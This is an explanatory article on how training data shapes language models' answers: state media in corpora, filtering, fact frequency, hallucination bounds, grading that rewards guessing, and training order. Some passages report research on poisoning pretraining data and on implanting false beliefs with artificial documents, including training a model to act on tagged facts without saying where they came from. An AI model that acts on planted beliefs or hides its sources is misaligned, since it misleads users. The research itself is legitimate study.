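Suppose 1,000 people approve of a new dam, 1,000 object to it, and a tenth of each group write a web page about it. A government ministry then sends newspapers an article praising the dam, which appears on 300 more pages, and censors delete 90 of the 100 critical pages. Flooding alone would make favourable pages four times as common as critical ones, and censorship alone would make them ten times as common. Together they make the ratio 40 to 1, though public opinion is still evenly split. The flooding leaves evidence in the corpus because copies of a text resemble each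 other, but the deleted pages leave no trace there.

Private groups can add text to training data too. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that outsiders can do this through public discussion pages, and developed a way to estimate how much of the text survives crawling and filtering. Governments can add text on a larger scale, and may do so without language models in mind.

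### Official wording in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of this influence. Five concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print.

The first study looked for copies of two sets of articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus made from web crawls. One set was about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other was about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. A program compared both sets with 189 million CulturaX documents and counted a match when two texts shared enough five-word sequences. Two research assistants checked a sample. Even among the weakest matches, one judged that 86% involved copying and the other 95%.

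More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, depending on the keyword, but stayed close to the average for football and the weather. Chinese Wikipedia's own site supplied about a fortieth as many documents. This may understate Wikipedia's presence, since other sites copy its articles, but when the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording, official wording was still about 12 times as common.

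Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 8% of all Chinese documents. The list of known sites was incomplete, so the true share is probably higher. Still, much of the official wording seems to reach the corpus through ordinary websites. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages shared passages with an official article rather than reprinting it. A match doesn't show that a page agrees with the government, since a critic's page that quotes an official statement at length could also match.

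Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so the second study tested what those models had memorised. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of the official text and about as many typical of the rest of CulturaX. They gave the first ten words of each to five GPT and Claude models. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The official phrases were unlikely to be easier to guess, because in CulturaX their opening words had more varied continuations than those of the ordinary phrases. The models had therefore probably seen the official phrases in training, perhaps many times.

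### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining in three separate runs:

- on scripted news articles;
- on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
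- on general Chinese web text from CulturaX, without the documents that resembled official text.

All three versions then received the same post-training, mostly in English. Another version, the baseline, received only this post-training. For each of 144 questions about Chinese politics, GPT-4o compared each of the three versions' answers with the baseline's and picked the one more favourable to China.

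After only 6,400 scripted examples, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two corpora also raised the figure, but by less. This figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, but some of the changes were large. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web text both said that it is. After 64,000 examples, the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

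The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, whose writing shares some tokens with Chinese. It also appeared in English. A newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern. Translating the post-training examples into Chinese reduced the effect.

A journal referee objected that a small model trained on little but propaganda is bound to repeat it, whereas commercial models learn from huge, mixed corpora in which propaganda is a small part. Waight and colleagues replied that much of the text about leaders and institutions on the Chinese web is official, but agreed that nobody outside the companies can run a fully realistic test. They also noted that text seen late in training probably has more influence, which would exaggerate the effect in their experiment. The result shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but not how far it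 has shifted those of commercial models.

### The same question in two languages

A model's answers tend to draw most on text in the language of the question. If official text has influenced commercial models, their answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, 70 about China and 191 about other subjects. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each answer was originally in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time for other subjects, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

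The researchers then used language models to judge answers to a larger set of questions. When the questions were about China, the judges chose the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable 68.8% of the time for answers from Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company showed the bigger gap. Several of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

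A fifth study repeated the test with questions from real people that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Users had asked ChatGPT 822 of them, and the other 130 came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again answered more favourably in Chinese. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, nearly half the requests were for new text, such as school essays, and about 30% were for information or opinions.

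The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language, so the country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language about its politics. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more the local-language answers favoured the country and its government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language answers were slightly less favourable. The differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders than for questions about countries and institutions.

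### Other explanations

Waight and colleagues say that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but that state control of the media best explains all of them.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English. This may account for some of the gap between languages, since general Chinese text also made Llama's answers more favourable in the third study. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar topics. If anything, the study understates the state's influence, because the general web text came from a censored internet, and some of its effect may be due to the removal of criticism. The sixth study also helps test the alternative, because if people always wrote more warmly about their own country in their own language, the gap should also appear for Norway and Denmark.

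Post-training could also produce a gap, for instance if companies trained their models more thoroughly in English and this made the English answers more critical. In the third study every version of Llama had the same post-training, so the differences between them came from the pretraining text. That doesn't rule out an effect of post-training in GPT or Claude. But to explain the sixth study, post-training would have to vary with press freedom across 37 countries. The pattern also held when the researchers compared against Spanish instead of English, and it mostly held with Chinese, except for Claude Sonnet.

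The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ from others in many ways. Models might also handle small languages badly and fall back on bland, positive answers, although Estonian and Icelandic are small languages too, and their countries have a fairly free press. The researchers also asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. Answers about the United States didn't follow press freedom in this way, which suggests the pattern isn't a general tendency to be positive in certain languages. Answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of less free countries.

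Most of the published figures come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since replicated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available at publication. A company could close the gap between languages by internally translating every question into English, but the official text would still be in the training data.

### Favourable answers and false ones

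The judges in these studies compared how favourably the answers portrayed a government, not how accurate they were. An answer that lists a leader's achievements and leaves out his purges may contain only true sentences, just as every mention of a green banana was true. The more favourable answer could even be more accurate, if the English answer was too harsh. But the claim that China is a democratic country is false if democracy requires competitive national elections. The scripted version of Llama supported that claim with the government's own term, "people's democracy".

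Two sources use questions with more definite answers. In a supplement to their paper, Waight and colleagues asked three models, in the languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccines. The models most often gave the American age, whatever the language. When a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the correct national age about 8% of the time when 60% of the language's speakers lived in that country, and about 17% when 98% did. The language of a question can change a factual answer. Official text seems to have made the answers more accurate in this case, because a health ministry's document is the best source for the country's vaccine schedule.

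*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested how state media affects models' answers about disputed territories. Four models answered 720 questions about who owns 251 territories after reading articles supplied with the questions. Adding Wikipedia articles improved the models' agreement with Wikipedia's position in seven of eight set-ups. Adding state media articles reduced it in eight of sixteen and improved it in two. This shows that state media can change the substance of an answer as well as its tone, though the models read the articles when answering rather than during training. Agreement with Wikipedia is also a debatable standard of truth, because Wikipedia has to take a position on a dispute too. The paper also found that Russian state media wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. Both describe the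 same change of control but disagree about whether it was legitimate.

### State media in other languages

Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be strongest where an institution produces much of the text on a subject, words it consistently, and writes in a language with little other text online and few speakers abroad. Li and colleagues provide data that can be used to look for such cases. Their dataset contains 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training corpora. They used an existing database to label each outlet as independent, like the BBC, or controlled, like Russia's RT.

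State media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. About 59% of the Uyghur state media pages and 60% of the Belarusian ones came from controlled outlets. State media can also supply a high share of pages without being under government control. They made up 7.7% of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic, all from independent broadcasters.

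Li and colleagues counted only pages on state outlets' own sites and found a share of 0.2% in Chinese. Waight and colleagues counted official wording wherever it appeared and found 1.64%. The corpora also differ, but a count by site can miss most of the official text in a language.

State media made up at most about 0.6% of English pages in any crawl, but controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The number of controlled pages more than doubled in 2016. The later jump in share, from late 2024, happened mainly because independent publishers blocked the crawlers and their page counts fell several-fold, which required no action by any government. These figures apply each outlet's 2025 label to every year, but with the 2022 labels the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

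### Filtering out a state's text

Some developers have tried to remove this material. The Latvian company Tilde trained TildeOpen, an open model for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe the filtering in *TildeOpen LLM*. They first dropped websites on blacklists of propaganda and disinformation, but still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. They therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the documents.

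Filtering by source can be justified whether or not the state's claims are true. If 300 pages carry the same script, they are evidence of one decision by one ministry, so they should count once. CulturaX's developers had already removed duplicate documents, but official passages survived inside pages that otherwise differed. In the dam example, deleting all 300 scripted pages would reduce the ratio of favourable to critical pages from 40:1 to 10:1. A blacklist would achieve much less. If it caught only 12% of the scripted pages, the share of matches in CulturaX that came from known official sites, 364 favourable pages would remain against 10 critical ones. Neither filter would restore the 90 pages that censors deleted.

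One objection to filtering is that it replaces one selection with another. Someone has to draw up the list of excluded outlets, and that may also be a government. Latvia's media regulator, for example, publishes a list of banned websites. Labels can also change suddenly. In 2025, the database that Li and colleagues used reclassified the American agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled, so a filter based on it would have started to remove decades of the agency's reporting. Smaller languages would lose the most. Excluding controlled outlets would remove about a tenth of all Uyghur pages, including any accurate reporting on local events.

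The objection is stronger against Tilde's filter by subject, which treats a Kremlin editorial and a Russian-speaking Ukrainian's account of the war alike. Deleting every page about the dam would remove the ministry's script, but also the ten critical pages that the censors missed. A model would then have to answer Russian questions about the war largely from text in other languages. Its answers may be more accurate as a result, but the five benchmarks that Bergmanis and colleagues ran on the base model test grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and general knowledge, so they don't show whether they would be.

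An unfiltered corpus can have a political slant too. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify large samples of English documents from open training data. Most documents had no political slant, but left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones in four pretraining corpora, and 4.46 and 6.28 times as common in two post-training datasets. The researchers also measured the positions of three families of models on eight policy issues, and these correlated strongly with the positions in their training data (0.88 on average).

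That correlation is weaker evidence of causation than it looks. The pretraining corpora agreed so closely with one another (0.96) that a model would probably correlate almost as well with a corpus it wasn't trained on. But their agreement shows that a political slant can arise without state coordination, and that different filtering methods may leave its direction unchanged.

Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what a corpus contains, rather than force it into political balance, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its data. The same standard can apply to filters. If a developer publishes a blacklist and keeps the deleted pages, other people can check what the filter removed and train a model without the filter, which a censor's deletions don't allow. Some filtering by source therefore seems justified where official copies crowd out other text, provided that the developer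 removes the copies rather than everything about the subject.

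## How often a fact is written and whether a model recalls it

A corpus could contain only true statements and still leave a model unable to answer many questions, because recall depends on how many times a fact appears as well as on its share among competing statements. The selection formula gives that share, as with yellow and green bananas. For most people, the corpus contains no competing dates of birth. If a single obituary gives a person's date of birth, the correct answer has a 100% share, but a model that reads the obituary once among trillions of tokens may retain nothing from it.

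In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found a strong correlation between models' accuracy on questions about a person, place or thing and the number of training documents that mention it. The "long tail" is the huge number of facts that few documents mention.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia and counted how often individual facts appeared in that text. A program counted a fact whenever one sentence named both of the things it connects, such as the Boeing 747 and its manufacturer. The models answered 26% to 33% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the fact appeared fewer than 1,024 times, and 79% to 89% when it appeared more often. Larger models did better on the rare facts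 but not consistently on the common ones.

The researchers fitted a curve in which the error rate after $x$ mentions is $0.88/(1+x)^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.084 and 0.120 depending on the model. Once a fact has more than a few mentions, a tenfold increase in mentions lowers the error rate by only 18% to 24%. The counts are rough, because a sentence can name Boeing and the 747 without saying that Boeing built the 747. Facts that appear thousands of times may also be easier to guess, so repetition may not explain the whole gap in error rates between common and rare facts.

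### Asking models for references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same pattern holds in much larger models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913 references in total. The topics ranged from "Energy", with 8.6 million works in the publication index OpenAlex, to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32.

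A program called SourceVerify searched databases for each reference and compared its title, authors, year, publisher or journal, and identifier with the records it found. A matching field scored up to 1, a field it couldn't confirm scored 0, and a contradicted field scored −1. The reference's authenticity score was the weighted average of these, or 0 if the average was negative. Multiplying this by a score for relevance to the topic gave a quality score between 0 and 1. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other researchers checked its accuracy without using his ratings. Its ratings matched those of human reviewers 94.4% of the time, and every mismatch was over a real paper that it had failed to confirm.

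For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best-fitting formula was

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of published works on the topic. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that rises from 0 to 1. According to the formula, ten times as much literature on a topic helps about as much as doubling the size of the model. A model with 8 billion parameters has an expected quality of 0.25 on a topic with a million works, and a model with 70 billion has the same expected quality on a topic with a thousand.

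The formula explains 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42%, and the amount of literature adds 18%. The paper's abstract also reports 74% to 94% within individual model families. Those figures seem to come from fits that use size alone, with only three to six models per family, so they don't show that the two-variable formula works better within a family. Some of the unexplained variance comes from differences in training, since models of equal size differed in quality by up to 0.23.

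The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models often named a real paper but got some details wrong. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, some 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Smith and colleagues recommend letting models look up such rare material instead.

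The number of published works is an imperfect stand-in for training frequency, which Smith and colleagues could not measure directly because they had no access to the training data of any model they tested. A broad topic also gives a model more papers to choose from. A model asked about health can list the ten most famous medical papers it remembers, but there may not be ten famous papers on dropout in rural schools. The effect of $S$ therefore reflects both how often the corpus repeats each fact and how many facts a model can choose from.

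A second test comes closer to measuring the frequency of individual facts. Smith and colleagues looked up how often other works had cited each paper that the models recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405B version. If papers with more citations appear more often in training data, these medians fit the expectation that small models recall only the most repeated papers and larger models also recall less repeated ones.

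### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain their formula by proposing that a model must store far more concepts than it can keep separate. A model represents a concept as a vector, a list of $N$ numbers. With more than $N$ concepts, the vectors can't all be at right angles, so retrieving one concept also picks up a little of the others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Two random vectors typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt N$, which sets the noise level.

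Suppose that the strength of a concept's signal is a power of its frequency $f$ in the training text. The model recalls the concept if the signal exceeds the noise:

$$f^{\,b}>\frac{1}{\sqrt N}.$$

Word and concept frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so take the frequency of the $k$-th most common concept in a topic to be proportional to $S^{d}k^{-a}$. Substituting this into the condition and solving for $k$ shows that the model recalls the most common concepts up to rank

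$$k^{*}\;\propto\;N^{1/(2ab)}\,S^{d/a}.$$

If $N$ is a power of the number of parameters, $\log k^{*}$ is a weighted sum of $\log P$ and $\log S$, like the expression inside the fitted formula. The sigmoid then keeps the predicted quality between 0 and 1.

This derivation assumes power laws between frequency and signal, between parameters and $N$, and between published works and frequency. The fit measures only their combined effect, so the experiment can't test them separately. The researchers also chose the sigmoid for convenience. The formula describes the results reasonably well, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

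### Facts that the corpus leaves out

A model with unlimited storage would still lack facts that never entered its corpus. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, for this reason, a model that predicts text well will make some plausible but false statements, called hallucinations, even if every training document is true.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One example is what and where a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Sums are different, because a model that learns the rules of arithmetic can correctly answer sums it hasn't seen.

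The first step is to estimate how much the corpus leaves out. Suppose each new document states fact $i$ with probability $p_i$. After $n$ documents, the expected probability that the next one states a fact absent from all of them is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. Nobody can observe it directly, but it is possible to count the facts that appear exactly once. As a share of all $n$ documents, their expected number is

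$$\frac1n\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},$$

which is almost the same quantity. The share of mentions that are the only mention of their fact is therefore a good estimate of the missing mass. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

The second step applies calibration to whole statements. A model is calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability occur, on average, that often in new text. A model that only repeated its corpus would give every unseen statement a probability of zero. If a fifth of new text states unseen facts, those zeros are too low, and a calibrated model has to spread roughly a fifth of its probability over statements it has never seen.

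Finally, the model can't tell which unseen statements are true. False ones vastly outnumber true ones, since there are many more lunches that someone didn't eat than lunches they did. Nearly all the probability that the model gives to unseen statements therefore goes to false ones. In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{Good–Turing estimate}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

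### An example with birthdays

Suppose a corpus mentions people's birthdays 10,000 times. It gives 2,000 people's birthdays once each, and the other 8,000 mentions are of 500 celebrities' birthdays. Dividing the 2,000 single mentions by the 10,000 total gives the Good–Turing estimate that about 20% of further mentions would be of someone whose birthday isn't already in the corpus.

Suppose someone asks a model for birthdays, choosing each person in proportion to how often such texts mention them. Even if the model recalls every date in its corpus, a fifth of the questions will be about people whose birthdays the corpus doesn't include. If it guesses those birthdays at random, it will get one in 365 right, so its overall error rate will be 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

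In this example, the model remembers the birthdays of the 2,000 people mentioned once, so its errors aren't about them. Their number indicates how many other people the corpus missed. The 20% is their share of all mentions, but they make up 80% of the 2,500 people in the corpus.

The 20% figure is an estimate that the 2024 theorem doesn't guarantee. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so the third term in the bound is 300/364, or 0.82, which is far more than 0.2. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved a version for questions and answers in which this term shrinks to 2/364. That version corrects for corpus size by $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples the correction is 0.90, so the theorem still guarantees nothing. With 100 million examples, if 20% are still unique, the correction is about 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model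 must err at least 18% of the time. They also proved that some calibrated model errs at most about 20% of the time, so no theorem of this kind could guarantee a much higher error rate.

These results assume that documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change, and that unseen facts follow no pattern. Real text only partly meets these assumptions. For example, Kalai and Vempala point out that a model could learn the habits of someone who eats the same lunch every day. The theorems also apply only to calibrated models. A program that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text very badly.

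### Other causes of error and replies

The 2025 paper also covers errors that don't come from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with judging whether a statement is valid. The judge sees an even mixture of true statements from the corpus and false ones drawn at random from $|E|$ possible false statements. A language model can serve as the judge by accepting any statement it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. Each false statement it accepts adds $1/(2|E|)$ to its error rate as a judge, but more than $1/|E|$ to the probability that it writes something false. Calibration limits how far statements below the threshold can change this comparison. The rate of false output is therefore at least about twice the rate of misjudgment.

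A model can misjudge statements because it lacks information or because it represents them badly. For example, models that process words as tokens can struggle to count letters. This distinction helps explain why the theorem and the experiment on references seem to conflict. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for models to invent references, because a publication usually appears in many places, such as journal websites, CVs and other papers. Yet Smith and colleagues found that most models often get references wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that these errors come from how models store such facts. A database of titles built from the same training text would be more reliable. It would fix errors about publications in the corpus, but it couldn't supply the birthday of someone the corpus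 never mentions.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, deliberately miscalibrated models by concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well, and the models hallucinated less. The size of the effect varied considerably with the model and the data, so the bound can't be used to predict the exact error rate.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that under assumptions similar to those of the original theorem, even a miscalibrated model will very probably make some false statements if it produces statements that are absent from its training data. More training data alone can't prevent this. But they too assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that infers Australia's capital from embassy addresses may produce a sentence that no document contains, and that sentence is much more likely to be true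 than a random guess.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about facts it did not learn from the corpus, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for that answer. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining.

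"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing then raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors by having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This lowered the ordinary accuracy of all four models because they also withheld some correct answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a one-point penalty for an error, the method raised all four models' scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer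 who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that makes the model more reliable.

Telling the models the penalty helped even without this method. GPT-5 would have scored 0.05 under the one-point penalty if it hadn't been told about it. But with stated penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by not answering at all.

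The experiment shows what each scoring rule rewards, but not how much less models would hallucinate if developers trained and selected them under different rules. The researchers also acknowledge that users rarely say how serious a mistake would be.

### Repetition and varied wording

Repetition can teach a model false facts as well as true ones. Training on 6,400 examples of scripted news changed Llama's answers about China. For *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) made 25 versions of the open model Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 artificial documents written as if one false fact were true. These models used the false fact in related tasks and often defended it when a question contradicted it. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also became less prominent in a readout of each model's internal activity, but only for the fact it was trained on.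 All 25 models were trained on the same number of documents, so the comparison doesn't show how many are needed to instil a belief.

Sutradhar and Roger do vary the number of documents in a different experiment, which tests whether a model can learn to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They then put 80 other false facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. The rate was 8% for the original model, 21% after training on one document per fact, 28% with 100 documents per fact, and 32% with 500.

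These figures measure how readily the model relies on the tag, since it had never trained on the facts in the test. Adding facts had a larger effect than adding documents about each fact. In a separate series with 100 documents per fact, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

Whether a model recalls a fact also depends on how varied the fact's wording is in the training text. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied this in *Facts in Stats*, using very small models and an artificial language. Each of 100 facts was a pair of symbols, inserted into sequences generated from ten templates, which stood for different ways of phrasing a sentence. The researchers varied how many templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine, while keeping the number of training steps the same. They then tested whether a model could complete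 a fact in a template where it had never seen that fact.

All the models eventually recalled every fact in the templates they had trained on. Models that had seen each fact in very few templates often failed to recall it in new ones, and for some kinds of new template no amount of further training helped. Models took longer to learn facts that appeared in many templates, so a moderate number worked best when training was short. With more training, the models that had seen each fact in the most templates overtook the others.

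If large models behave similarly, 300 copies of one article will teach a fact less well than 300 independent accounts of it. A model trained on the copies might complete a sentence from the article but fail to recall the fact when asked about it in other words. The experiment is too small and artificial to show how large this difference would be. The spacing of repetitions may matter too, because a model can forget a fact between exposures.

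### When memory and the prompt disagree

A model's memory can be out of date. Argentina's men were football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model whose training data predates that final needs to get the result from its prompt. In other cases the prompt is wrong and the model should rely on its memory. Yu and colleagues (2023) tested conflicts between prompt and memory by stating a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asking for the country's capital. Models were more likely to give the remembered answer for countries that appear often in training text.

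In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the test on 31 models, using 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They estimated how often each country's name appeared in the training data from its frequency in general English text. The effect appeared in 17 of the models but not in two of the larger ones, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Their 36 trillion tokens of training text may have mentioned even the rarest countries often enough for the models to learn the capitals firmly. Or general word frequency may be a poor guide to what that text contained.

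Larger models relied on memory more often overall, partly because they had memorized more. Some small models never gave a book's correct author when the prompt named a false one, but they also couldn't name the author when the prompt left out the false statement.

A fact's frequency can make a model more likely to remember it, but other features of the prompt could matter more in determining whether the model used that memory. In Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. In some newer models, unrelated text lowered that share. Replacing the question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points.

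## The order in which text is learned

The order in which a model sees documents during training can change what it recalls, and so can the order of words within each statement, even if the facts in the corpus stay the same.

For any fixed parameters $\theta$, the total loss over a corpus is a sum with one term per document, $L(\theta)=\sum_i \ell(d_i;\theta)$, so it is the same in any order. But training never computes this sum. It takes a small batch of documents $d_t$, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on that batch, and moves on to the next:

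$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\ell(d_t;\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the result depends on the order of the steps.

Suppose a toy predictor learns from the 100 documents about Australia's capital, 60 naming Sydney and 40 naming Canberra. Its one parameter is its probability for Canberra, which starts at 0.5. After each document, the parameter moves 5% of the way towards 1 if the document names Canberra, or towards 0 if it names Sydney. This is gradient descent on squared error. Averaged over the 100 documents, both squared error and cross-entropy are lowest at 0.4. If the Sydney documents come first, the predictor ends at 0.87. If the Canberra documents come first, it ends at 0.04. If the order is random, it usually ends near 0.4.

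### How a fact fades between exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues measured this effect in real models, one fact at a time, in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. They then resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), and inserted the passages into the training batches. The model saw each passage once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words, with 100 steps between repetitions. After every step, they measured the log probability the model gave to key phrases.

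Each exposure to a fact raised its log probability within a few dozen steps, and the log probability then fell while the model trained on other text. Between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$ after the last exposure, the share of the gain that remained fell by about $a\log(t_2/t_1)$, so every doubling of the elapsed time reduced it by the same amount. A model learns a fact when new exposures raise the fact's log probability faster than it decays.

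Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the remaining gains were similar. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. However, a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than one pretrained on 170 billion.

Chang and colleagues infer that a model can learn to state a fact only if the interval between mentions stays below some limit. Beyond that limit, the model loses the whole gain from one mention before it sees the next, so the gains never accumulate. This would help explain why models struggle with facts that few documents mention. The exact figures for the limit are uncertain because the researchers estimated it by extending their fitted lines until the gain reached zero. The estimate also depends on the training set-up, and it became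 dozens of times smaller when they cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, directly tested how the position of text in training affects what a model memorises. They trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions, some up to 256 times, in different parts of the run. The finished model had not memorised text inserted only in the first quarter, but when the insertions came only in the last quarter, it recalled more of them than a model trained with them spread throughout the run. The researchers recommend putting sensitive text early so that the model forgets it. The same effect means that recall of a true fact with only a few mentions depends partly on where shuffling places them, though larger models need fewer repetitions.

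### Whether a model can tell old from new

A model might also retain a trace of when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for such a trace in Llama 3.2 1B. They replaced the names in facts about 16,000 famous people with meaningless aliases, so that the model couldn't draw on its pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned the model on one group after another. Then they asked the model about the aliases in a new form of question and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text.

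When the researchers averaged the activations for each group and plotted them along a suitable direction, the six averages lay on a nearly straight line in the order of training. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to activations, distinguished aliases in the first group from those in the last more than 90% of the time, including aliases it had not been trained on. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence explained only a little of this.

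Training on an earlier group again moved that group to the most recent end of the line, so the line mainly reflects when the model last saw a group, not when it first did. But recency isn't the only influence. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved it towards the recent end. And after 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, when the model had seen every group equally recently, a probe could still tell the first group from the last about 63% of the time.

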